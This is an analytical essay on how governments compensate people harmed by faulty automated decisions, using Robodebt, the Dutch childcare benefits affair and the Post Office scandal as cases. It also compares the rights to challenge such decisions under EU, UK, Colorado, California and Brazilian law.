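The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action eight days before the Amato declaration. In May 2020, with that case heading for trial, the government promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based on averaging. Refunds began on 27 July and did not require anyone to win an appeal. By 16 November, 16 weeks later, the government had returned A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had collected, or 94%. By March 2021 it had also cancelled the debts of 50,518 of the roughly 52,000 people who had paid nothing.

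The refunds did not make up for the time people had gone without their money. The first settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, provided A$112 million, including legal costs, to compensate them for that time. Each person's share depended on how much money the agency had taken and how long it had kept the money, and the average was at most about A$260. People did not have to register to receive their share.

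Murphy saw little evidence at the time that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later brought thousands of documents to light, including some showing that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Two members of the class action used the new evidence to challenge the settlement. They wanted to claim for misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials had harmed people by continuing the scheme when they knew it was unlawful or did not care whether it was.

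This led to a second settlement of A$475 million for losses such as financial harm, distress and psychiatric illness. Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The Royal Commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to RNZ's *Australia agrees to record $528 million payout to victims* (2025).

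| Remedy | People | Amount | Registration needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts cancelled | 52,000 who had paid nothing, plus others who had paid part | A$1.01 billion | No |
| Payments refunded | 381,000 | A$751 million | No |
| First settlement | 394,000 | A$112 million, including legal costs | No |
| Second settlement | About 125,000 registered | A$475 million | Yes |

The Robodebt refunds and both settlements come to at most A$1.41 billion, including up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs in the second settlement. News reports often put the cost to the government at A$2.4 billion, but that figure appears to include A$1.01 billion in cancelled debts, which the government had never collected and had no right to demand.

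About 125,000 people registered as claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Beach put the registration rate at about 34.4%, which he considered neither impressively high nor troublingly low, noting that many of those affected probably struggle with any bureaucracy. One objector had warned that people would not expect to have to register because they had not needed to the first time. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, people who missed the deadline lost their claim to compensation but were still bound by the settlement unless they had opted out.

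Registration also kept the cost down. People who had repaid money they did not owe can choose a flat A$1,750 without proving any loss. Paying that to all 394,000 people who qualified for the first settlement would have cost about A$690 million, far more than the fund contains. Any money left over goes back to the government.

The government already had records of whom it had charged and, in most cases, a way to pay them. A payment for psychiatric illness requires evidence that only the person can supply, so it had to involve some form of claim. But the government could have made the flat payment by dividing a fixed sum among everyone eligible, as it did in 2022.

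As of 21 October 2026, Gordon Legal, which runs the scheme, expected to make the flat payments between that month and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The agency didn't say how many people had been paid. Parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says the exemptions will stop the payments counting as income for people on benefits. Without the exemptions, the payments could have reduced those people's benefits under the same income test that had been wrongly applied.

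### What should trigger a look-back

Australia carried out its look-back about three years after the tribunal made the fault clear. To avoid such a delay, an agency needs rules that trigger a look-back whether or not its managers want to admit a mistake.

A cluster of successful appeals is a good trigger for a look-back. The tribunal or the agency would record the reason for every reversal. If, say, five reversals in three months rejected the same rule, the agency would have 30 days either to appeal publicly or to begin a look-back. Murphy wrote that the government could have spared people great distress over Robodebt by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission recommended a system to alert officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal and policy issues. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the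 commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The tribunal's replacement, which opened in October 2024, has a special panel for cases of wider significance.

Some clusters will occur by chance. If an agency monitors 500 rules and each has a 1% chance of a meaningless cluster in any quarter, it can expect five false alarms a quarter. Before it stops using a rule, it should check perhaps a hundred recent decisions made under it. This would take a few days and would have exposed the fault in income averaging.

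Faults that people rarely appeal produce no such clusters, but a random sample of unappealed decisions can reveal them. If a fault affects a share q of decisions, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A sample of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of decisions. The auditors also need to record the cause of each error. In the earlier example of a deployer with a million adverse decisions, a sample of 1,000 unappealed decisions contained about 41 errors. If 25 of those errors had the same cause, that fault would probably affect about 24,500 people.

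American food stamp agencies have used this kind of audit for decades. Each state re-examines a random sample of cases, and federal staff check some of the results. Officials could see from these audits that Colorado's error rate had risen after its new benefits system went live.

A random audit can fail if the reviewers have a reason not to find mistakes. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied the US board that decides veterans' benefits appeals. For nearly 15 years, the board sent a random 5% of draft decisions to a team of lawyers, who told the judge about any legal error before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, the researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases fairly. Across nearly 600,000 cases, review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. The board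 also used the reviews to report its accuracy, so finding more errors would have made it look worse. The comparison could not detect improvements that affected all cases, such as better training.

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial with food inspectors near Seattle in which peer review did better. Half the inspectors spent about four months visiting restaurants in pairs and scoring them separately. They disagreed on 60% of visits and discussed the disagreements in weekly meetings. On their own inspections, they then recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the other inspectors. Restaurant kitchens differ from benefit claims, but an agency could easily have two reviewers independently decide the same sample of cases. Frequent disagreement would suggest that a rule is unclear.

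About two-thirds of the 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action had debts based on income averaging, so even a sample of ten would almost certainly have included some of them. But auditors who checked only whether the system had averaged correctly would have passed every one of those debts. Auditors have to compare decisions with the law and the person's real circumstances, and they should not report to the managers who run the system.

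### From freezing the system to reporting the results

Once the agency has confirmed a fault, it should stop using the rule for new decisions and suspend any collection based on old ones. A pause costs the agency less for old debts than for current benefits, as it does during an appeal. Someone also has to decide when it is safe to restart. Centrelink resumed cancelling people's payments in October 2026 despite welfare groups' warnings that legal concerns were unresolved, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). An independent audit of the corrected system would be a better basis for restarting than the agency's own assurance.

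The agency then has to find everyone affected. Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2021) divided the work for the first settlement into sorting the debts, finding and notifying people, and calculating and paying their shares. Sorting was slow because the agency's records did not show which debts belonged to which legal category, so staff had to inspect some files by hand. The accounting firm KPMG checked the sorting and the payments, and Gordon Legal could represent people who disputed their category. If an agency stored the rule version and data behind every automated decision, it could start a review of past decisions with a database search and avoid most of the manual work.

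The next choice is whether to re-examine each decision before reversing it. Australia refunded debts based wholly or partly on averaging, although it had argued in court that some people really did owe money. Let g be the share of people who truly owed what they paid, R the average amount paid, and c the cost of checking one case. Checking first saves the government money only if:

g × R > c

On average, people had repaid about A$1,970. If 10% of them owed the money, checking every case before refunding it would save an average of A$197 per case, so checking would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. Reconstructing someone's earnings from payslips several years old could easily cost more, and the other 90% would wait longer for their money. Reversing by default therefore makes sense for most small debts. It makes less sense when a reversal could endanger others, for example by restoring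 an unsafe driver's licence.

The agency should publish how many people the fault affected, how many it has found and paid, and how many it is still looking for. Most of what is known about the reach of the Robodebt refunds comes from evidence in the class action, without which outsiders might have had only the government's promise to pay.

### Cost, finality and correct decisions

Look-backs are expensive, but much of the cost comes from waiting and from handling claims individually. Administering the second settlement will cost an estimated A$56.9 million, or about A$455 for each registered person, which is more than the average payment under the first settlement. A look-back in 2017 would have involved fewer people, more recent payslips and less interest. The litigation funder that helped pay for the second case received A$35 million from the compensation fund, about half of what it had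 asked for. In August it went to an appeals court over its payout, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

Agencies also object that decisions must be final at some point. Finality also protects the public from having a benefit reopened years after they spent it. An agency can correct old errors and keep this protection by using look-backs only to change decisions in people's favour. The second settlement did this in a small way. The Federal Court had to set aside its own 2021 orders to approve it, but the government agreed not to take back anything it had paid under them.

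The risk of undoing correct decisions is a good reason to define the fault narrowly. About 202,000 people in the class action got nothing from the first settlement because their final debts were based on real income information, usually their own payslips, and they had not paid more than they owed. Many had gone through the same frightening process, and some objected to being left out, but cancelling their debts would have treated properly calculated debts as errors. If an agency cancels a debt but still suspects the person was overpaid, it can investigate again, this time with evidence of what they earned in each fortnight.

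## Paying compensation to tens of thousands of people: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Australian government knew how much money it had taken from each person, but in the Dutch childcare benefits affair the harm often went beyond money. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed the childcare benefit of tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Some lost a job, a home or their health while they struggled to repay. The government was still putting this right at the end of 2025, and had by then spent about €6.9 billion on it, according to *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a set of official answers to parliament.

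### How much of it was software

Parents received the benefit in advance, and the tax authority settled the final amount after the year ended. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was discriminatory. Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that by the end of 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints from parents and found racial discrimination in 28.

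The model influenced whom officials checked, but officials and judges decided what happened next. A parent had to pay part of the childcare bill herself, and if she could not prove that she had paid her full share, she had to return the benefit for the whole year. Suppose she received €9,000, had to pay €1,000 herself and had receipts for only €800. Under a proportionate rule, she would have repaid a fifth of the benefit, or €1,800. The tax authority would have demanded all €9,000, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

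The government now looks for five signs that officials were biased against a parent. These include stopping her benefit without looking at her individual case and refusing it over the slightest irregularity, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. None of the five signs involves the risk model. Officials could have treated parents just as harshly if they had picked them at random, so removing the model would have spread the harm more evenly but not prevented it.

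### The flat payment and the full assessment

Parents had until the end of 2023 to register with UHT, the government body that runs most of the recovery operation. UHT first made a quick check for signs that the tax authority had wronged the parent. If it found any, she received a flat €30,000, a sum the cabinet had agreed in December 2020. In a later full assessment, a personal caseworker listened to her account, and UHT worked out what had happened in each year. UHT finished the first checks at the end of 2024 and nearly all the full assessments a year later.

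Most of the figures below are for the end of 2025:

| Route | People who came forward | People helped | Average amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment and full assessment | 69,577 | 43,753 | €40,400 |
| Overdue private debts | 21,227 | 15,502 | €13,900 |
| Payments to children | 122,715 known to UHT | 115,368 | €7,000 |
| Payments to former partners | 8,434 | 5,261 | €10,000 |
| Actual damage | Over 20,000 by June 2026 | 3,348 | €76,000 on the most productive route |

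The first check missed many eligible parents. About a third of the parents UHT eventually recognised (14,805) had failed it and passed only at the full assessment. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing it. Of the roughly 35,000 who failed it and carried on, about 42% succeeded. If those who gave up would have succeeded even half as often, about 1,100 of them each missed out on at least €30,000.

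In the full assessment, UHT calculates compensation with a formula. The parent gets back the benefit she wrongly lost, plus 25% of that amount for financial damage and €500 for every half-year her problems lasted, up to the date of UHT's decision. If she lost €9,000 and waited ten years, the formula gives:

9,000 + 2,250 + 20 × 500 = €21,250

That is less than the flat payment, so she keeps the €30,000. About 60% of recognised parents ended up with exactly that sum. Among them, parents who had passed the first check could wait years for a full assessment that brought an explanation and an apology but no more money. The assessment still seems to have been worth something to them, since parents rated it 7.1 out of 10 on average and their caseworkers 8.2.

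Parents who disagree with UHT can object, and by the end of 2025 UHT had received 19,903 objections and had yet to settle 8,703. Of the objections it formally decided, it accepted 37% at least in part. The law allows at most 18 weeks for a decision, but the advisory committee alone was taking 21 weeks on average. Parents can claim a penalty payment when UHT is late, and these payments had reached €59 million. Courts also set deadlines for UHT in 17,937 cases, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. UHT could not find enough senior lawyers, so it probably could not have decided objections much faster even to avoid the penalties.

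### Debts, children and other harm

Many parents had fallen behind on other bills, and without debt relief their compensation would have gone straight to their creditors. Public bodies paused a parent's debts to them when she registered, and automatically cancelled most debts from before 2021 once UHT recognised her. By the end of 2025 they had cancelled €1.06 billion. For private debts, she had to submit the bills, and the state paid arrears that had fallen due between 2006 and June 2021. She typically had an answer within about eight and a half weeks. Bailiffs also send the office a monthly list of court debts that parents have not submitted, so that staff can phone those parents.

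The rules for private debts treat parents differently depending on how they coped. The state clears a parent's arrears if she stopped paying her bank, but if she borrowed from her sister to keep up the payments, she usually gets nothing for that loan. An informal loan counts only if there is a court judgment or a notarised deed. She can claim for the loss that made her borrow, but only through a slower route.

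Children receive up to €10,000, depending on their age, and UHT found most of them without an application. The payments total about €800 million. The state may have to pay more. In questions to the government, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) pointed to a ruling published on 25 November 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. If other courts rule the same way, UHT could face claims from a group almost three times as large as the recognised parents.

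Some of the harm is hard to value in money. Authorities placed children from a number of affected families in foster care, and the government promised to review all of their files. In September 2026, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reported that this review would not go ahead for now. Families could learn from a review whether the removal had been justified, which a payment cannot show them. Municipalities also help families with housing, work and health, and had drawn up 23,675 support plans by the end of 2024. The help still differs between municipalities. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that a bill the cabinet sent to parliament in October would set out the steps and deadlines more clearly.

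### Claims for actual damage

A parent who lost her house may need far more than €30,000. At first she could take a claim for more to the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, an expert committee that examined cases individually. It had issued only 1,403 opinions by the end of 2025. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government added faster routes.

On the most productive route, a parent tells her story to SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien, and an analyst turns it into a statement of losses. SGH and the ministry had planned for 14,000 settlements in 2025, but the route produced about 1,300. Fewer parents had entered it than expected, and until August the ministry checked every statement itself. A third route, in which the state negotiated with parents and their lawyers, had produced 182 settlements with a median of €74,480.

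In December 2025 UHT opened MijnHerstel, a website where parents list what happened to them and receive a standard amount for each kind of loss. SGH uses the same amounts. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long, yet four in five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents may expect more money from SGH or not want to explain their losses on a website run by the government that caused them. The choice also fits the experiments in which people preferred a human reviewer and a chance to take part.

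The preference for SGH has created a new queue. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (September 2026), Moinat asked the government about a 180-day wait before SGH starts on a claim. SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete 675. At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 requests it had that summer would take two years, even if no new ones arrived. The government wanted to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027 but is now likely to miss that date, and each year of delay costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

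### What it costs to assess claims one by one

Suppose a government has 40,000 claimants and needs 60 staff hours to assess each of them, or 2.4 million hours in total. If 400 staff each worked 1,500 hours a year, they would need four years. At €60 an hour, the assessments would cost €144 million, or €3,600 per claimant.

Sixty hours is not a pessimistic assumption. SGH expects to need about 120 full-time analysts to handle 100 parents a week, or roughly 35 hours per parent before counting managers, lawyers or anyone who later hears an objection. UHT grew from 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. Judging by its yearly staff numbers, it used roughly 8,000 staff-years between 2021 and 2025, or about 170 hours for every person who registered. Those hours also covered objections, children and much else, but not the work of SGH or the municipalities.

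A flat sum avoids most of this work. Suppose the claimants' real losses look like this, and the government pays everyone €30,000, which happens to be the average loss:

| Real loss | Claimants | Error in a flat payment of €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 24,000 | €20,000 too much |
| €40,000 | 12,000 | €10,000 too little |
| €120,000 | 4,000 | €90,000 too little |

If staff only check that each person is eligible, at six hours per person, the same 400 staff can finish in less than five months. The government saves about €130 million in staff costs and pays out the same €1.2 billion. But the 4,000 people with the worst losses receive a quarter of what they are owed, while the 24,000 with the smallest receive three times their loss.

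The Dutch government paid everyone the flat sum and then let people claim more. In the example, 16,000 people would do so. Assessing them takes another 960,000 hours, so the whole job takes two years instead of four. The government saves €72 million in staff costs compared with assessing everybody, but pays €480 million more in compensation because nobody has to return the excess. Everyone has €30,000 within five months, and the worst-hit get the rest sooner. Getting money to families before they lose their homes may well justify the extra spending.

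The government could avoid the extra €480 million by setting the flat sum at €10,000. In this simplified example, the same 16,000 people would ask for an assessment. Real losses are more spread out, so a lower sum would lead many people with losses of €15,000 or €20,000 to ask for one too.

The Netherlands still has to pay for individual assessment despite its flat payment. According to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, it has budgeted about €4.3 billion for 2026 onwards, with roughly a quarter for running the schemes and the rest for payments to families and their support.

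### Who has to apply, and who qualifies

The childcare scheme depended on people coming forward, so the number of recognised parents, 43,753, does not indicate what share of all victims it reached. Palmen acknowledges that a large share of affected parents cannot get through the process alone, often because of poor digital skills, mental illness, or difficulty with reading or with Dutch. By January 2026, 20,632 parents had signed up for free legal help, but they had to know about it first.

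UHT paid people without an application when it could identify them from its records. It compensated about 4,800 people this way who had debts from rent, healthcare or child benefits. Officials had wrongly accused them of intent or gross negligence and therefore refused them a payment plan or a debt settlement. The tax authority had recorded these accusations, but in the childcare cases a parent's own account is often the only evidence of biased treatment. An agency that records why it stopped each benefit can compensate more people automatically if it later finds that it was wrong.

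A large flat sum makes mistakes about eligibility expensive. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC, which cited seven people close to the assessments. NRC reported that UHT had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The dispute is partly about proof that letters were sent. UHT could treat a parent as a victim if the tax authority had stopped her benefit for not replying and could not show that it had written to her. The tax authority had a database of the letters it sent and received. After an investigation by the government's audit service, Palmen reported in February 2026 that the database was reliable and that ignoring it might affect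 whether the payments were lawful.

The ministry rejects NRC's figure. It argues that the database shows only that the tax authority sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded, and that a parent can qualify on several grounds at once. These are good reasons to doubt the precise number, but an assessor could still have used the database to decide which cases needed a closer look.

Robodebt refunds were fairly small, so it made little sense to check each case before paying. When the payment is €30,000, it is worth spending up to €3,000 on a check even if only one applicant in ten is ineligible. That would pay for 50 hours of work at €60 an hour. A generous scheme therefore needs a more careful first check than a refund scheme does.

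The ministry will not reopen the assessments or ask for the money back. That seems right even if NRC is correct, because the affair began when the government demanded large sums from parents who had already spent the money. The government should also bear the cost of a poor eligibility check that it designed.

### What parents must prove, and to whom

Once a parent qualifies, the government has to decide how much proof to ask for. The standard amounts at SGH and MijnHerstel spare her much of the work of proving what each loss cost. Since the summer of 2026 she can instead choose an individual calculation, which is meant for losses the standard amounts cannot cover. She then has to show that it is plausible that the affair caused her loss and that the loss was as large as she claims. If she lost her business in 2013, she may need accounts from 2011 and evidence that it would have survived.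 It is reasonable to ask for this evidence for a claim of €300,000, but gathering and checking it would take too much time for a claim of €5,000.

Victims also have reason to distrust an assessor who works for the government that harmed them. UHT therefore sent its intended rejections to an independent committee, which considered about 34,500 cases. In 2025 the committee disagreed with UHT in just over 3% of them, and UHT always followed its advice. If each disagreement led to a flat payment to the parent, the review was worth about €900 per case, enough to pay for 15 hours of work at €60 an hour. Even a low rate of disagreement can therefore justify an outside check when the payments are large.

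Checking every award is harder to defend, because a sample will reveal an assessor who consistently pays too much or too little. When the ministry stopped examining each of SGH's statements and moved its quality checks outside the process, parents no longer had to wait for a second official to review the same losses.

### The Post Office schemes in Britain

Britain faced similar choices after the Post Office scandal. From 1999 the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported branch shortfalls that often did not exist. People made the decisions based on these reports, and for years they believed the software over the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Managers demanded the missing money from the sub-postmasters, prosecutors charged them with theft or false accounting, and courts convicted more than 900.

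By early 2024, appeal courts had overturned only about a hundred of the convictions, one case at a time. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest without waiting for anyone to appeal. This look-back by statute may have cleared some people who really had stolen, but continuing case by case would have left many innocent people with a criminal record until they were too old to benefit from having it cleared.

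Compensation has been less simple. In 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million, but most of the money went on legal and funding costs, and the government later had to set up another scheme for them. Other schemes covered sub-postmasters who had not sued and those with convictions, so what people could claim depended partly on how they had challenged the Post Office. By mid-2025 the schemes had paid about £1 billion to more than 7,000 people.

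The British schemes also offer fixed sums, usually £75,000 for people without a conviction and £600,000 for those whose conviction a court or Parliament quashed. But a British claimant who accepts the fixed sum gives up the chance of a larger award, whereas a Dutch parent can take her €30,000 and still claim more. The British version saves assessors more time, since each person who accepts leaves the queue, but it also puts the risk on the claimant. A sub-postmaster might think a full assessment is equally likely to give her £120,000 or £40,000. The average is £80,000, but if she is 70 and in debt, she may sensibly take the £75,000, even if a lawyer could have told her that her claim was worth £120,000.

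In July 2025, the public inquiry into the scandal, led by Wyn Williams, recommended that the government pay for legal advice for claimants in the largest scheme. Until then, they had had to choose largely without it. A government could reduce the need for such advice by treating the fixed sum as an interim payment, as the Dutch did, but it would then have more claims to assess.

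## Legal rights to challenge automated decisions, and who can enforce them

The Australian, Dutch and British governments compensated people only after years of lawsuits, press coverage and official inquiries. Someone whose case never becomes a scandal needs a legal right she can use on her own, and an enforcer who can punish a deployer that ignores it. Existing rights differ considerably from place to place.

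| Law | Decisions covered | Notice | Explanation | Data correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Significant ones that software makes alone | When the deployer collects the data | On request | Yes | Usually |
| EU: AI Act | Significant ones based on a high-risk system's output | From December 2027 | On request, but perhaps not yet | No | No |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant ones without meaningful human involvement | Yes | On request | Yes | Yes |
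| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Ones that software materially influences, in seven fields | Before the decision, and within 30 days of a refusal | The software's role; more on request | Yes, except scores and predictions | If commercially reasonable |
| California: privacy regulations | Significant ones in which software substantially replaces people | When the business collects the data | On request | Under general privacy law | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
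| Brazil: data protection law | Ones that software makes alone | No specific duty | On request | Yes | A review, but not necessarily by a person |

The Colorado and California rules apply from 1 January 2027.

### Which decisions count

Suppose a lender's own software scores an applicant, and a loan officer spends a minute on the score and her application before refusing her. She has rights in Colorado, because the Act covers any decision in which the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. She probably has none in California if the officer understood the score, considered her other information and had the authority to approve her. Zweifel-Keegan adds that California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, whereas Colorado's Act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.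 California's regulations also exclude insurance and public benefits.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR protects her only if the officer's minute was a formality. When Article 22 does apply, it is stronger than the American laws because it bans deployers from leaving a significant decision entirely to software unless this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

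It is debatable when automation is "necessary" for a contract, since a lender with loan officers could have asked one of them to decide. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed resolving this in the lender's favour by letting software decide alone even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal was part of a package of digital bills. The EU adopted the bill amending the AI Act on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The proposed change to Article 22 is in a separate bill on data law, so the July vote left the article as it was.

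Britain has already loosened its version of the ban. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed deployers to let software decide alone in most cases, if they inform the person, hear her objections and arrange human intervention when she asks. The old ban survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British loan applicant can still contest a refusal, but she can no longer object that the lender had no right to automate it. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could decide that a minute's review by an officer is enough.

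Brazil's law gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a provision that would have required a person to carry out some of the reviews. A deployer can therefore answer an appeal by running another program, which may repeat the original mistake. If a deployer refuses to explain a decision by citing trade secrets, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

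In California, a business must either let people opt out of automated decisions or let them appeal afterwards to somebody who can overturn the result. Opting out could prevent an error, but people have to do it before they have any reason to expect one, so an appeal will be more useful for most people. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring and admissions software that only assesses a candidate's ability to perform and does so without unlawful discrimination. A rejected candidate will find it hard to check whether the software meets those conditions.

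### An explanation that may not be due until 2027

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a person made the decision, such as a loan officer refusing an applicant, as long as they based it on the system's output. The system must be used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits.

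It is unclear whether anyone can use this right today. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, like most of the Act. In July the EU postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and AKOS gives no new date for it, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But the postponed rules include those that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. A lender can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that it doesn't have to explain its decisions under Article 86 before then.

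The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, but an applicant should not rely on it until a court has ruled. Meanwhile, she may not know to ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is among the postponed rules.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act doesn't require it to resolve the person's case.

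### What Colorado leaves out

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect. A senator introduced the new Act on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The legislature dropped several duties, including reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act*. Those duties would have made companies look for harm in advance. The new Act mostly depends on people to notice a bad decision and object to it, which most of those affected never do.

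The Act also excludes several kinds of decision that have done much of the harm elsewhere. It gives no rights to someone whose post a platform removes, because it does not cover content moderation, which in Europe falls under the Digital Services Act. Fraud-prevention technologies are excluded, so a Colorado agency with a system like Michigan's MiDAS could argue that it owed the accused neither an explanation nor a review. Most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt too, including Medicaid programmes, so the exemption would probably cover an algorithm like the one that cut home care in Arkansas. In employment, the Act covers only work that may make someone an employee, which leaves out most drivers for ride-hailing apps.

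Some secrecy about fraud detection is reasonable, and another part of the Act already allows it by excusing deployers from any disclosure that would compromise legally required fraud controls. The Colorado General Assembly could have relied on that narrower exception and still guaranteed people accused of fraud a notice and a human reviewer.

Where the Act does apply, people can correct false facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant with a stranger's debt in her file could get the debt removed, but she could not correct a score that treated a payment she missed in hospital like any other missed payment. She could only ask for human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act creates no private right to sue, so she could not use it to challenge a refusal in court.

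Deployers must keep records for at least three years, and these may include the software version behind each decision. That would make a look-back much easier, but three years is fairly short. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government stopped it, so under a three-year minimum its earliest records might have been deleted by the time it ended.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

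The attorney general had to write detailed rules before the Act took effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained at a hearing on 26 October about conflicts with existing laws and the tight schedule. Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. According to Staney, the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, 43 days before the Act took effect.

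The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that such a promise binds nobody. The objection is fair, because the next attorney general could drop the promise.

Crenshaw also opposed a draft rule that would have made deployers name every source of a person's data. Sources can be hard to trace if a lender buys data from a broker that buys it from others. But if the lender says only that the data came from a "consumer reporting agency", the applicant doesn't know which of the three bureaus has the stranger's debt. Crenshaw's fallback was to have deployers name only the company that supplied the data directly. That would solve the applicant's problem as long as that company had to name its own supplier.

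Businesses also wanted to keep final scores confidential because competitors or fraudsters might use them to reconstruct a model. One person's score reveals very little about a complicated model, and she may need it to judge whether to ask for a review. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft would have required deployers to present such information in a form that helps her decide, not in unexplained internal codes.

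Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause.

By the time of the hearing, a lawsuit had already given businesses some of the delay they wanted. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued the attorney general over the 2024 law. It argued, among other things, that the law violated free speech and would force AI developers to promote the state's views on racial justice. The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side. The parties then agreed to pause enforcement because the legislature might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

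Magistrate Judge Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) approved the pause on 27 April and extended it to any replacement passed in the same session, which includes the new Act. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, so the deadline is 17 December if the adoption on 19 November counts as final. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on 16 November, shows no such request. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the legislature removed many of the provisions xAI attacked, so some or all of its claims may be moot.

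The order bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs until 14 days after the court rules on the injunction. If the court rules on 1 March 2027, deployers could ignore the Act for its first 74 days without ever facing a penalty, unless the court changes the order. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so no one else could act on those violations.

### Who can enforce each law

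| Law | Who can enforce it | Can the victim get money? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Data protection authorities; the person, in court | Yes, for proven harm |
| EU: AI Act | National supervisory authorities | Not under the Act |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | The data protection regulator; the person, in court | Yes, for proven harm |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | The attorney general | Only if the attorney general seeks it |
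| California: privacy regulations | The state privacy agency and the attorney general | No right to sue over automated decisions |
| Brazil: data protection law | The data protection authority; people and groups, in court | Yes, including for collective harm |

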